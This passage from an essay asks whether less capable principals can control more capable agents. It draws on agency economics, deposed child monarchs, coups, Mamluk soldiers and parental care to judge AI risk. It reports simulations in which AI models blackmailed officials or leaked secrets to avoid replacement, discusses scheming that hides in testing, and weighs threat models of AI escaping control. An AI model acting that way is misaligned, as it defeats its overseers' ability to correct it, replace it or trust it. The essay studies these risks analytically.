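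He concluded that those who say AI is radically different from the cases economists have studied bear the burden of argument, and noted that Google Scholar listed 234,000 papers with the keyword "principal-agent". He also thought it too early to work on the problem, since nobody yet knew the details of powerful AI. Companies now sell AI agents that book flights and write software, so his point about timing is much weaker, but his point about the burden of argument is not.

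### What the agent does with its earnings

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, wrote the most thorough reply. They first asked Christiano whether he expected very high rents, and he said no. He worried that ordinary rents would make AI systems *collectively* better off. People have so far been the only superpower on Earth, and the rents would enrich a competitor. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans richer in absolute terms as long as the two countries don't come into conflict. Even without a conflict, he thought people should care about their share of influence over the future as well as their wealth.

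In the model with the more able manager, each project yields 80 after the cost of effort, and the manager gets 8 of it. A thousand such projects leave the owners with 72,000 and the managers with 8,000. Both are richer than before, and the managers, who started with nothing, now have a tenth of the total. The model doesn't cover what the managers do with that wealth. Carlier and Davidson point out that if an agent saves its wages, buys a gun and shoots the principal, the principal is much worse off, but no economist would count the shooting as agency rent. The shooting happens after the agent has done the job it was hired for.

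Hanson and Christiano turned out to agree that if people own the AI systems, most of the wealth those systems create will go to the owners, just as slave owners took most of what slaves earned above subsistence. Rents are the part of that wealth that the owners fail to collect. They need not be money, since an AI system might instead gain extra computing time or influence over the people it works with. Carlier and Davidson note that a system whose operator switches it off after each task would have trouble saving anything up.

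So the size of the rents matters, and agency theory could help estimate it. Rents are usually higher for more complex and opaque tasks, because whoever does them is harder to monitor. Competition usually lowers rents, and AI systems should face plenty of it, since copying a program is much easier than training another worker. Carlier and Davidson mention both effects and do not claim to know which is stronger. I would add from Hanson's own list that copies of one system may also coordinate easily, which makes agents harder to manage.

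### Options that the owner does not know about

In the older scenario associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, a very capable system causes a disaster by pursuing the goal its designers gave it in a way they never thought of. This fear doesn't depend on what happens after the job.

We can add this to the model by giving the manager one more option, which the owner does not know exists, and changing nothing else. The manager gains 30 by taking this option, and the owner loses 500. The manager can expect only 8 from working hard, so the manager takes the 30. The manager is no more hostile than before, and the owner has written the contract that was best in the earlier version.

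Nearly all of the damage comes from the owner not knowing about the new option. Suppose that the manager must choose between that option and the work. An owner who knew about the option could raise the bonus to about 44, which would make hard work worth 30 to the manager as well. The owner would then keep 50, which is 22 less than before. An owner who does not know about the option loses 500.

The core of Carlier and Davidson's reply is that most agency models assume the principal knows every action open to the agent. In these models, a more capable agent chooses better from a fixed set of options that both parties know. The models therefore leave out the concern of people who worry about accidents, which is that an AI system is likely to discover options its designers have not thought of as it becomes more capable.

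The microeconomist Daniel Garrett offered an example in which a principal rewards an agent for lowering carbon dioxide and thinks that carbon capture is the only way to do it. If a chemical reaction would also lower carbon dioxide but indirectly kill everyone, the principal may end up paying the agent to kill everyone. Garrett thought economists have had little reason to write papers about this because the conclusion follows so directly, and he warned against taking the lack of papers as evidence that such things cannot happen. His example was based on a misremembered version of a story by Stuart Russell. In Russell's story, a machine develops a catalyst that reverses the acidification of the oceans but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air.

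Carlier and Davidson don't think that adding such options to the models would teach us much. A few economists have tried it. In one of their models, an employer doesn't realise that a worker can improve short-term results at the expense of the firm's future, and the worker does so. The outcome depends entirely on what the modeller assumed, as it did above, where the result of 500 was itself an assumption. LeCun has said that simple terms in an AI system's objective would easily prevent harmful actions, but no agency model can show whether whoever wrote those terms thought of everything.

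### A thin literature on weak principals

Hanson's 234,000 papers also contain very little about principals who are less clever than their agents. Carlier and Davidson searched extensively, consulted several contract theorists, and found two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. The economist Takuro Yamashita told them that such models are possible but that few people have needed them. Economists who study limited reasoning mostly want to know how companies exploit customers or employees who make mistakes, so in their models the agent makes the mistakes. Carlier and Davidson did not publish a list of what they looked through, and they may have missed some papers. Even so, Hanson's claim that economists have not found smarter agents more dangerous means less if economists have hardly studied cases where the principal is less clever.

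The results are also sensitive to assumptions. Carlier and Davidson quote the textbook *Contract Theory*, which warns that economists can obtain "very few general results" about the best form of contract, and that useful conclusions come from adding detailed assumptions about the case at hand. In the table above, the owner gains 12 if the manager's new skill helps with hard work and loses about 7 if it helps with coasting, so knowing only that the manager is smarter is not enough to predict whether the owner gains or loses.

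The model assumes that agreements are enforced, so the owner pays the bonus when the project succeeds and the manager cannot take the company's money. In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, Stuart Armstrong objected that Hanson's case depends on institutions that stop agents from abusing their power. He argued that people cannot count on these institutions to restrain powerful AI. Carlier and Davidson partly agree. They think courts and police will still be able to enforce agreements while AI systems are about as clever as people, or if other powerful AI systems do the enforcing. They add that if enforcement fails, people will promptly notice and stop using AI.

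I don't think the record of companies supports that last step. At least two thirds of corporate frauds go unnoticed in ordinary times, and shareholders kept buying Enron's stock for years. The paper also mentions contracts that hold without a court because both sides want to keep doing business together, but doubts that these would help. An AI system that the police could not restrain would probably gain little from further dealings with people, since it could copy itself to do the work or force people to do it.

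Hanson was not persuaded. He said he had never called the literature strong evidence against high rents, and had only put the burden of argument on those who expect AI to be radically different. He argued that real employers and investors are unaware of things all the time, and that if models without unawareness had failed to explain a large part of real agency problems, economists would have had every incentive to build better ones. He also called the objection that a theory rests on unproven assumptions a stock complaint, since one can say that of any theory in any field.

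Hanson has a point about unawareness. Enron's shareholders had no idea what its executives were doing with its partnerships, and the economy survived. But shareholders' ignorance is tolerable because the law limits their losses. A shareholder in a bankrupt company loses only the price of the shares, and most shareholders spread their money over many companies. They could not lose 500 on a project worth 100. Whether people would have any such protection against a superhuman AI depends on how much harm it could do, and as Carlier and Davidson say, we can't learn that from the agency literature. Hanson's demand for an argument is fair on this question, though economists can't supply one for either side.

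### AI systems in the agent's place

More recently, lawyers and computer scientists have applied agency theory and agency law to the AI agents that companies now sell. In law, an agent acts for another person, the principal, by agreement and "subject to the principal's right of control" (*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, 2026). But a principal may have this right without being able to exercise it. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) asks whether the methods that hold human agents to their duties would let people control AI agents, and finds problems with all of them.

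Pay is the clearest example of a control that may not carry over to AI. Bonuses work on chief executives because chief executives like money, but an AI system pursues whatever its training has led it to pursue, which need not include money. Developers could try to make it care about its own earnings, but this would recreate the conflict of interest that agency law exists to deal with, and in terms of the model, the owner would have to start paying the manager rents. A system that valued its own freedom might also resist being shut down.

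Audits and performance reviews are harder to apply to AI agents because the agents work quickly and at large scale, and because people cannot easily judge the quality of some of their work, such as the business decisions of an online shop. People could use other AI systems as monitors, but Kolt notes that these may fail in the same ways. People can dismiss an AI system as long as they can manage without it and it doesn't prevent them. Fines, prison and disgrace don't deter software, but they can still deter the company that built it. Kolt makes liability one of three principles for governing AI agents, along with visibility and inclusivity. By inclusivity he means that an agent should not serve its user so single-mindedly that it harms others.

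Kolt also thinks that the usual tools often address the wrong fault. Shareholders fear that a chief executive will be disloyal, whereas an AI agent often does harm through incompetence, as when a customer service system gives wrong information about a company's policies. That is true of many failures, but AI models have also acted disloyally in simulations. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) cites tests by Anthropic in which models from every developer examined sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets to competitors when this was the only way to avoid being replaced or to reach their goals.

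Rauba and colleagues focus mainly on systems in which one AI model assigns tasks to others. The supervising model cannot see everything the others have read, and it cannot tell from their internal numbers why they acted as they did. If their goals also differ, the supervisor is in the position of the owner in the hidden-effort model. Researchers use *scheming* for AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals, and Rauba and colleagues divide it using a distinction from economics. A system that hides harm it is doing now is a case of hidden action, like the manager who coasts. A system that behaves well during testing so people will trust it later is a case of hidden type, like the seller of a bad used car who knows more about it than the buyer does.

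The second of these is the Stalin problem in economists' terms, and economists have some remedies for it. An employer can test applicants, or offer contracts that only honest ones would accept, much as a warranty costs the seller of a bad car far more than the seller of a good one. Rauba and colleagues want researchers to design similar arrangements for AI, along with audits that begin when a system behaves oddly. Their example is a gold mine whose owner cannot see how hard the miner works. They set the miner's bonus at 100, but with the costs and probabilities they give, 30 would be enough, so the miner collects a rent of about 57 instead of 10.

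The mistake is easy to correct, but the miner at least wants the bonus, and an AI system might not. Rauba and colleagues admit that nobody has a clear idea of what a contract with an AI system would be, and suggest treating its public release as the moment of signing. Developers can train a system to try to change what it wants, which shareholders cannot do to an executive. If training worked reliably, developers would not need to offer a bonus, but if it works only sometimes, they must still find out whether it worked on the system they have made.

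## Rulers deposed by regents, guards and armies

Unlike shareholders who distrust a chief executive, a child monarch cannot sue, sell shares or wait for a takeover, and the adults who run the kingdom know far more and command the soldiers. Hanson still chose a child monarch as his example of someone who gains from clever agents. There have been many child monarchs, so his example can be checked against history.

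### Hanson's child monarch

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson asked readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, looking for people to manage the kingdom. He thought it far from obvious that the child would on average be worse off with a smarter agent, or with a smarter pool of agents to choose from. He found it even less obvious that the most capable agents would leave the child as badly off as possible, and he suspected the opposite. One reason to agree is that an incompetent steward can lose the treasury and the border forts without meaning any harm.

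In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, Armstrong replied with a list of names. Edward V of England was twelve, the age in Hanson's example, when he became king in April 1483. His uncle Richard governed for him as Lord Protector and lodged him in the Tower of London. Richard then had a preacher declare Edward illegitimate, and took the crown as Richard III within three months of Edward's accession. Nobody saw Edward after that summer, and Richard probably had him killed. Athitayawong was ten when he became king of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, in 1629. His chief administrator removed him after 36 days and became king himself.

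Armstrong's other case fits less well. The Empress Dowager Cixi put the Guangxu Emperor of China on the throne in 1875, when he was three, and ruled as regent. In 1898, when he was 27 and had just ordered sweeping reforms, she placed him under house arrest. He kept the title of emperor until he died ten years later. It is hard to see Cixi as his agent, since she had picked him.

None of the three chose his guardian, whereas Hanson's child compares candidates before choosing one. But having a choice might not have saved Edward. Richard had governed the north of England ably and loyally for Edward's father for about a decade, and anyone judging by past performance would have chosen him.

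Armstrong concluded that Hanson had looked only at economics, where institutions are strong and someone punishes agents who behave too badly. In politics, an agent may be stronger than anyone who could punish him. Armstrong added that advisers have deposed many adult emperors, kings and tsars, and that agents betray their principals "to the utmost" when they can get away with it.

A reader of Armstrong's post objected that a list of deposed children has an obvious selection bias, because it leaves out the child kings who grew up and reigned in peace. The reader asked whether advisers deposed children more often than adults. If they did not, that would be some evidence that a wide gap in wisdom between ruler and adviser does not make delegation more dangerous, and the worry about AI is largely about that gap. Armstrong replied that he had mentioned child rulers only because Hanson had, and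 that he meant deposition as an example of a betrayal that economists rarely consider.

The reader's test is a good one, but it compares weak and strong principals who face similar agents. Hanson's thought experiment held the child fixed and made the agents smarter, which is closer to the situation with AI, where the systems improve and people stay much the same. The reader granted that the adviser's absolute ability might matter too. Nobody seems to have scored regents for ability across many kingdoms, so there is data only for the comparison between younger and older rulers.

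### Who lost their thrones

Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, traced how 961 monarchs in 42 European states left the throne between 1000 and 1800. About a third were deposed, meaning that domestic enemies murdered them, forced them to abdicate or killed them in a civil war. Kokkonen and Sundell mainly wanted to compare three rules of succession: primogeniture, in which the eldest son inherits; agnatic seniority, in which the crown goes first to the king's brothers; and elective monarchy, in which the elite chose the next king, usually from the royal family.

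| | Primogeniture | Election | Agnatic seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Deposed, on an older coding that leaves out most murders | 8% | 21% | 43% |
| Average age at accession | 26.0 | 30.4 | 35.3 |
| Average reign, in years | 21.6 | 12.4 | 9.1 |

Monarchs who succeeded by primogeniture were the youngest and the least likely to be deposed. Kokkonen and Sundell estimated the effect of age separately from that of the succession rule. Each extra year of age at accession was associated with a risk of deposition about 2 percent higher, so the estimated risk for a king crowned at thirty was roughly 50 percent higher than for one crowned at ten. On the older coding, the effect was about half as large and could not be distinguished from chance.

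They argue that youth helped a king because nobles supported him in return for a share of his income, and a young king could promise to keep sharing it for decades. The difference in age between a king and his heir also mattered. A son can wait for the throne, but a brother of nearly the same age as the king may not live long enough to get it. Monarchs whose brothers succeeded them were between four and six times as likely to have been deposed as monarchs whose sons did. Part of that difference arises because a brother who overthrows a king often takes his place.

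These figures do not support the idea that boys were easier to depose than men, and Armstrong's list looks unrepresentative. But the figures are a weaker test than they seem. Kokkonen and Sundell fitted a single trend across all ages and did not compare children with adults, which could hide a special danger to small children. Kokkonen and Sundell also treat a regent as a servant of the nominal monarch, whatever the regent does with the kingdom.

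The second and more serious limitation is that a count of depositions misses rulers who kept their thrones but controlled nobody. *Royal Childhood and Child Kingship*, by the historian Emily Joan Ward, opens with Henry IV of Germany, who was eleven in the spring of 1062. The archbishop of Cologne invited him to look at a new ship on the Rhine, pushed off once the boy was aboard, and carried him 40 miles to Cologne. The archbishop and his accomplices thereby took over the government from Henry's mother. Henry remained king throughout, but he controlled nobody that spring, and many child kings with long and peaceful reigns controlled nobody for years.

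Tables of deposed monarchs also omit heirs who were killed before they could rule. Ward's *Minor Monarchs*, in History Today, counts nearly 100 rulers in Europe and Byzantium who succeeded before the age of 15 between 500 and 1500. In the early centuries of that period, relatives often killed boys to keep them from ruling. After the Frankish king Chlodomer died in 524, his brothers had two of his young sons murdered before they could claim a share of the kingdom. By the 11th century such killings had become less common, and a claimant's youth was no longer a convincing reason to pass him over.

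Ward describes some of the things that protected the later boys. Kings took their sons to councils and feasts and had some crowned early, so that the nobles were committed to them before the old king died. In 1212 King William of Scotland and his son swore loyalty to the four-year-old heir of King John of England. Four years later that child became Henry III, with the knight William Marshal as guardian of king and kingdom. Henry reigned for 56 years. Ward (2017), in *Child Kingship in England, Scotland, France, and Germany, c.1050*, examines kidnappings, rival claims and opportunistic violence in the four kingdoms, and disputes the view that a child's reign was necessarily more violent than an adult's accession.

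A child king also grows up. A regent who robs him will have to deal with a resentful adult king in a few years, while one who serves him well can expect a reward. AI systems would not have this reason to behave, because people cannot expect to become as capable as their machines by waiting.

Families helped adult rulers more than child rulers, who had no sons of their own. Wang (2018), in *Sons and Lovers*, found that among more than 1,000 monarchs in China and Europe, those with at least one son had a 50 percent lower risk of deposition. Kokkonen, Krishnarajan and colleagues (2021) found that relatives protected monarchs against other members of the elite, but that male relatives did little to reduce the danger from inside the family, such as the uncle who deposed Edward V.

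Rulers of all ages became safer over time. The criminologist Manuel Eisner studied 1,513 monarchs who died between 600 and 1800. According to the University of Cambridge, 22 percent of them died violently, and murder accounted for 15 percent of all deaths. Kokkonen and Sundell report that Eisner's murder rate fell from 1.1 per 100 years of rule in the 11th century to 0.19 in the 18th.

The spread of primogeniture is one possible cause. In the year 1000 only a few states in Iberia practised it, and by 1801 every surviving European monarchy did. Kokkonen and Sundell quote Rousseau's remark that people would rather risk having "children, monstrosities, or imbeciles as rulers" than quarrel over the choice of good kings. According to *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*, election and inheritance by brothers had the advantage of producing adult rulers who were readier for battle.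 Foreign enemies deposed more kings in states with primogeniture during its first two or three centuries, perhaps because those kings were inexperienced. Yet all 11 states that kept to election or seniority throughout lost their independence, while 10 of the 19 that kept to primogeniture survived.

This is the best support for Hanson in the history of monarchy. A kingdom could do well for centuries with a mediocre person at the top, provided the able people below agreed on who that person was. But Europe took some eight centuries of trial and error to settle on the rule, and many kings were killed in the process. Another reader of Armstrong's post made a similar point about institutions in general, and doubted that people would have as long to develop them for AI.

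Hanson's claim was also about averages. A third reader pointed out that only one powerful system has to turn dangerous for Christiano's fear to come true, and expected cleverer agents to make successes bigger and failures more damaging. Both claims can hold for the same kingdom, since it may gain a little every year from an able minister and then lose everything to him.

### How governments control armies

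Soldiers can depose adult rulers, as regents can depose child rulers. Most leaders of authoritarian regimes who left office between 1946 and 2008 did so by unconstitutional means, and in more than two-thirds of those cases people inside the ruling elite removed them, according to figures by the political scientist Milan Svolik that Kokkonen and Sundell cite. Elected governments are in a similar position, because no cabinet could win a fight against its own army. The government controls the law and the budget, but the army could take control of both by force.

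Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, has written the best-known account of why armies nevertheless obey. *The Civil-Military Problematique* (1996) explains that a society needs an army strong enough to protect it, but such an army is also strong enough to threaten it. His book *Armed Servants* (2003) applies the principal-agent model from economics. Civilian leaders decide how closely to watch the military. Officers then decide whether to do what the civilians want, which Feaver calls working, or to pursue their own preferences, which he calls shirking. Officers who dislike a planned war can shirk by exaggerating what it would cost, leaking the plan to the press or delaying. If the civilians find out, they can punish the officers by blocking promotions, cutting a favourite programme or forcing a general to retire.

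Officers shirk when they gain more by it than they expect to lose. Suppose, with invented figures, that they gain 10 by getting their own way and lose 40 if punished. If civilians detect and punish shirking one time in five, the expected loss is 8 and the officers shirk. If closer monitoring raises the chance to three in ten, the expected loss is 12 and they work. Feaver used this reasoning to explain why American generals defied civilians more openly in the 1990s than during the Cold War. The generals disagreed with civilian leaders more often, and they expected milder punishment from Bill Clinton, who had avoided service in Vietnam.

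One assumption of the model is that a dismissed general will leave. Harry Truman dismissed Douglas MacArthur, one of the most famous American generals of the time, in the middle of the Korean War in 1951, and MacArthur flew home. If the army had sided with MacArthur, Truman could not have forced him to leave.

Rulers have tried several ways to keep the army from siding with its general against them, including dividing the command. Saudi Arabia keeps a national guard separate from its regular army, so that each can block the other. The US constitution makes the president commander-in-chief but forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time. Dividing forces so that they cannot easily combine against the government may also make it harder for them to fight an enemy together.

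Guards' loyalty can also depend on pay. The Praetorian Guard protected the Roman emperors, but in AD 193 its soldiers murdered the emperor Pertinax, who had tried to discipline them, and sold the throne to a senator who promised each of them 25,000 sesterces. He reigned for nine weeks, until Septimius Severus took Rome with his legions, dismissed the entire Guard and filled it with his own men. The guards had served only until someone offered them more money, and it took a larger army to control them.

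Most democracies rely more on professional norms. Samuel Huntington argued in *The Soldier and the State* (1957) that civilians should leave officers alone in military matters, and that officers who take pride in their profession will in return stay out of politics. Feaver thinks this leaves out the monitoring and punishment that go on all the time. But he also relies on a norm, that civilians have a right to be wrong, so officers should advise against a bad order and then carry it out. An officer who believes this will accept dismissal even though the government could not enforce it.

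Finally, soldiers come from the society they guard, and many are loyal to it rather than to their commanders. In April 1961 four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. De Gaulle went on television and radio in his old uniform and forbade every soldier to obey them. Conscripts across Algeria heard him on transistor radios, many refused to follow their officers, and the revolt collapsed within days. The generals had the better troops in Algeria, but they needed the cooperation of thousands of people, each of whom could decide for himself. People might lose this protection with AI, because copies of a single system would probably decide alike.

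### Coups since 1950

The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne have counted how often these controls fail. They define a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the chief executive, and count it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Their original dataset, published in 2011, lists 457 attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, or between seven and eight a year, of which 227 succeeded. Africa and the Americas together accounted for about two-thirds of the attempts and Europe for less than 3 percent.

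Coups became rarer after the Cold War but still happen. Between August 2020 and November 2025, soldiers took power once each in Myanmar, Guinea, Sudan, Niger, Gabon, Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau, and twice each in Mali and Burkina Faso.

Soldiers who openly try to seize power, then, succeed about half the time. Governments are safe mainly because soldiers seldom try, and in countries such as Sweden or the United States nobody in the army regards it as an option. The dataset omits cases in which governments gave way before soldiers attempted a coup. A president who drops a plan because the generals dislike it has lost some control without any coup, as Frederick the Great did when his officials ignored his decrees on serfdom. The dataset also omits plots that the police broke up in secret, so it undercounts both failures and successes of control.

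Whether this record is reassuring depends on which part of it applies to AI. Feaver's calculation would apply to any agent that expects punishment and wants to avoid it. The norm that makes a general go home took generations to establish among particular officers in particular countries. It never took hold in many other states that also pay their armies and have constitutions that forbid coups.

### Soldiers trained to be loyal

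Some rulers tried to avoid the problem by raising loyal soldiers. From the 9th century onwards, Muslim rulers bought boys from distant peoples, converted them to Islam, trained them for years as cavalrymen and then usually freed them. Such a soldier was called a *mamluk*, Arabic for "owned". He had no local family, land or tribe to compete with his duty to the master who had raised him. Among cases of a weaker party controlling a stronger one, this may be the closest to LeCun's plan for AI, because the rulers tried to make their soldiers loyal instead of looking for people who already were.

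Al-Salih Ayyub, who became sultan of Egypt in 1240, bought large numbers of mamluks after other troops deserted him. Most were Kipchak Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea. He housed his best regiment, the Bahriyya, on an island in the Nile at Cairo, and its soldiers seem to have been well trained. Louis IX of France invaded in 1249, and the sultan died during the campaign. His widow, Shajar al-Durr, hid his death, and the Bahriyya went on fighting. In February 1250 they destroyed the French vanguard at Mansura, and in April the Egyptians captured Louis.

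By then al-Salih's son Turanshah had arrived to take the throne. He gave offices to followers he had brought and made it clear he meant to get rid of his father's men. On 2 May 1250 a group of Bahri officers killed him. The mamluks made Shajar al-Durr sultan and, within three months, replaced her with Aybak, one of their commanders. For a while they also kept a small boy from the old dynasty as joint sultan to give the new government some legitimacy. Former slave soldiers and their descendants ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

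Al-Salih had made his soldiers loyal to him, but they were also loyal to one another, and their loyalty did not pass to an heir who threatened them. He could not have discovered this by testing them, because while he lived, loyalty to him and loyalty to his dynasty led to the same behaviour. Developers who train an AI system to be loyal face a similar uncertainty about what it has become loyal to. Turanshah might have survived if he had left the Bahriyya in their posts, but a ruler who would lose his throne if he tried to dismiss his guards no longer controls them.

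The new rulers did not solve the problem either. They kept buying boys to train as soldiers, and their own officers overthrew their sultans. Al-Nasir Muhammad became sultan in 1293 at the age of eight, lost the throne to his regent the next year, and got it back in 1299. He gave it up in 1309 because his officers left him no power, then returned in 1310 and ruled for three decades. Over the next 41 years, twelve of his descendants held the title, most of them as figureheads for the officers who had chosen them.

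The Mamluk case also helps explain slavery, which Burt proposed as a counterexample in the letters by Withers and Burt. Slaves and slaveholders were equally able, so Hinton's rule about gaps in intelligence does not apply, and organised force decided who ruled. After a revolt in 1739, South Carolina passed a law that restricted slaves' movement, assembly and access to weapons, and made it a crime to teach them to write. The sultans of Egypt, by contrast, gave the Mamluks horses, weapons and command of the army.

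Slaveholders lost control wherever the people they held managed to organise and arm themselves. In the French colony of Saint-Domingue, about half a million enslaved people lived under some 30,000 white colonists. They rose in 1791, while revolution divided the French. Spain, at war with France, armed some of them, including Toussaint Louverture, who became their leading general, and in 1804 the colony became the independent state of Haiti. Burt ended his letter by remarking that people who deliberately hand over the management of their affairs to AI will deserve everything they get. Such people would resemble the sultans much more than the planters.

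## Infants and the parents who care for them

A newborn cannot walk, talk or hold up its own head, and its parents are clearly more capable. They could put it down and leave, but hardly any do, and most get up several times a night for months. Natural selection has had far longer to make parents loyal to their children than the sultans of Egypt had to make their soldiers loyal, and it has worked better. The sultans raised boys to be loyal soldiers, but the soldiers killed the first heir who threatened them. The relationship between infants and parents is the one exception Hinton allows to his rule, and since August 2025 he has offered it as a model for AI.

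Hinton set out the proposal at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. Egan reported in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* that he said trying to keep people "dominant" over "submissive" AI systems would not work. He warned that AI might one day control people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with candy. His remedy also compared AI to an adult with a child. He proposed building "maternal instincts" into AI models so that they "really care about people", and said, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me." He said it was not clear to him how to do this technically.

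He later told Zhao that technology executives imagine themselves as the boss of a very intelligent assistant, or as the captain in Star Trek who says "make it so" and leaves the crew to work out how. In Hinton's version, people are the babies and the mother is an AI they have built. In his October 2026 talk at the Starmus science festival in Tenerife, he also compared AI to a tiger cub that may eat its owners once it grows up, according to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026).

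### What makes parents care

Hormones partly explain why parents care for infants. Oestrogen and progesterone prepare the body for birth. Prolactin and oxytocin, which drive milk production and labour, also act on brain pathways that make caring for a baby rewarding, according to an illuminem opinion piece summarising a 2014 review by James Rilling and Larry Young.

A change in the blood can make a rat start caring for pups much sooner. A female that has never had a litter usually avoids strange pups, but after living with them for most of a week, she starts to lick them and carry them to her nest. Joseph Terkel and Jay Rosenblatt (1972) connected the bloodstreams of pairs of rats, one that had just given birth and one that had never been pregnant. The never-pregnant rats began looking after pups about 15 hours later, on average. Blood from mothers a day before or a day after they gave birth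 did not have this effect.

People depend less on the hormones of birth, since adoptive parents and fathers also become devoted to babies. But fathers' hormones do change. Lee Gettler and colleagues (2011) followed 624 young men in the Philippines for four and a half years. Among those who found a partner and became fathers, testosterone fell by a median of 26 percent in the morning and 34 percent in the evening, much more than among those who stayed single and childless. Fathers who spent at least three hours a day on childcare had lower testosterone than fathers who did none.

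Babies' looks also affect even strangers. Melanie Glocker and colleagues (2009) altered photographs of real infants to give some rounder faces and higher foreheads, and others narrower faces and lower foreheads. They asked 122 students how cute each baby was and how much they wanted to take care of it. The rounder faces scored higher on both questions than the narrower faces and the unaltered photographs. In a second study, they scanned the brains of 16 women without children and found that more babyish faces produced more activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward. Saying that one wants to look after a baby in a photograph is very different from actually caring for one, but these volunteers had no connection with the babies.

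Parents in very different places respond to crying in similar ways. Marc Bornstein and colleagues (2017) observed 684 mothers at home with babies about five months old in 11 countries, including Cameroon and South Korea. When the baby cried, mothers in all 11 countries tended to pick it up and hold it, or to talk to it.

Natural selection favours parental care because parents and children are closely related. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton showed that a gene for helping a relative can spread when the benefit to the relative, multiplied by how closely the two are related, is greater than the loss to the helper. Parent and child are related by one half, so a gene for parental care can spread if the child gains more than twice what the parent loses. Mothers are also under social pressure, as Hinton mentioned at Ai4. Grandparents and neighbours criticise parents who fall short, and courts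 intervene in bad cases.

### What the infant controls

A baby's crying determines when its parents wake up, and usually gets it milk, warmth or company within minutes. The parents decide almost everything else, including where the baby lives, who looks after it, which language it will speak and when it stops getting milk. When a nurse vaccinates the baby, a parent holds it still while it cries, even though the parent finds the crying hard to bear.

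The infant therefore steers the parent by setting off a motive the parent already has, and the parent decides what to do about it. The baby did not create the motive and cannot repair it or replace a parent who lacks it. Crying may even make matters worse for a baby whose carer has run out of patience. Ronald Barr and colleagues (2006) looked at Californian hospital records of babies with injuries from shaking. The number of cases rose and fell with the babies' age in much the same way as normal crying does, but a few weeks later. This fits with what many of the adults responsible have said, that the crying set them off.

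If control includes the power to correct or replace the other party, then people have lost control of AI in the future Hinton considers good, and they are fine. He more or less accepts this when he says that nobody can fire their mother. Babies do well without that power over their parents, and they would be in danger if their parents obeyed them. Someone who cannot judge what is good for them may be better off with a wise and devoted carer than with an obedient servant, and people may be in that position with superhuman AI.

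A mother's care, however, is meant to help her child become independent. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) draws on the psychologist Alison Gopnik's view that a good carer supports the other person's own growing ability to act, and on the writer Brian Christian's point that carers often go against what someone wants now for their own good. These fit together in raising a child, because parents overrule a toddler partly so that nobody will have to overrule the adult. People would never outgrow a superhuman AI, so it might never stop overruling them.

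Russell, whose gorilla comparison resembles Hinton's argument, has described a future in which people no longer know how to run their own civilisation and become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". Rousse thinks the loss would go deeper than knowledge. He describes caring as a set of skills, such as putting a vague worry into words or committing oneself to something without a guarantee, and he expects people to lose them if machines leave no occasion to practise them. Hinton's proposal does not rule out an AI mother that does so much for people that they lose these skills.

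### Where parental care fails

Even a devoted parent does not want exactly what the child wants. In *Parent-Offspring Conflict* (1974), the biologist Robert Trivers used Hamilton's reasoning to show why. Suppose another month of nursing would raise a baby's chance of survival by 3 percentage points and lower that of the mother's next baby by 4. The mother is equally related to both, so natural selection favours stopping. The baby is fully related to itself but only half related to a full sibling, so the harm to the sibling counts as 4 × ½ = 2. That is less than 3, so natural selection favours babies that cry for more milk. Mother and baby are in conflict whenever the harm to the sibling is between one and two times the benefit to the baby, or between one and four times if the next baby has a different father.

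Trivers noted that a baby can't throw its mother to the ground and nurse whenever it likes, so it has to use psychological means, such as acting younger or hungrier than it is.

The conflict exists because a parent has more than one child to provide for, and a caring AI would have more than eight billion people. Hinton doubts the usual talk of aligning AI with human values because people have conflicting values. He told Zhao that it is like asking someone to draw a line parallel to two perpendicular lines. His own proposal has the same problem, and he has not explained what the mother should do when some of her babies want something that would harm the others.

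Some parents fail their children altogether. In *Mother Nature* (1999), the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy argued that a human mother's commitment to a newborn depends on her circumstances, especially on whether others will help her raise it. Monkey and ape mothers very rarely abandon or kill a healthy infant of their own. Human mothers have done both in many societies, usually in the first days after birth. In the late 18th century, the foundling hospital in Paris took in several thousand babies a year, and most died.

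Hrdy writes that when a charity hospital in 19th-century Paris made poor mothers stay and nurse their babies for eight days after the birth, the share who later abandoned them fell from 24 to 10 percent, although the mothers were just as poor as before. In the 1990s, a maternity hospital in St Petersburg began to keep mothers and newborns together and to encourage early breastfeeding. Natalia Lvoff and colleagues (2000) reported that abandonments there fell from about 50 per 10,000 births in the six years before the change to about 28 in the six years after it. Neither hospital had a control group, and a lot else changed in Russia in those years, so the true effect might be smaller. But both results suggest that a mother's instinct to care for her baby is not fully formed when she gives birth, and that contact with the baby does much to develop it.

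In 2022, officials in the United States confirmed about 22 victims of abuse or neglect for every 1,000 children under one. Neglect was the most common kind, and the person responsible was usually a parent. Rebecca Wilson and colleagues (2020), at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, calculated an infant homicide rate of 7.2 per 100,000 a year between 2008 and 2017, or about one baby in 14,000. On the day of birth the rate was ten times as high. Parents did not commit all of these killings, and officials never hear about some of the neglect.

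This is an impressive record for infants, who can do little but cry. Some of the credit belongs to people other than the parents, such as the grandmother who takes over or the doctor who notices a bruise. Each failure also harms only one baby, or perhaps a few. If one AI system looked after everybody, a 2 percent failure rate would be closer to a 2 percent chance that everyone came to harm than to 2 percent of people coming to harm.

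### LeCun, Li and the charge of sexism

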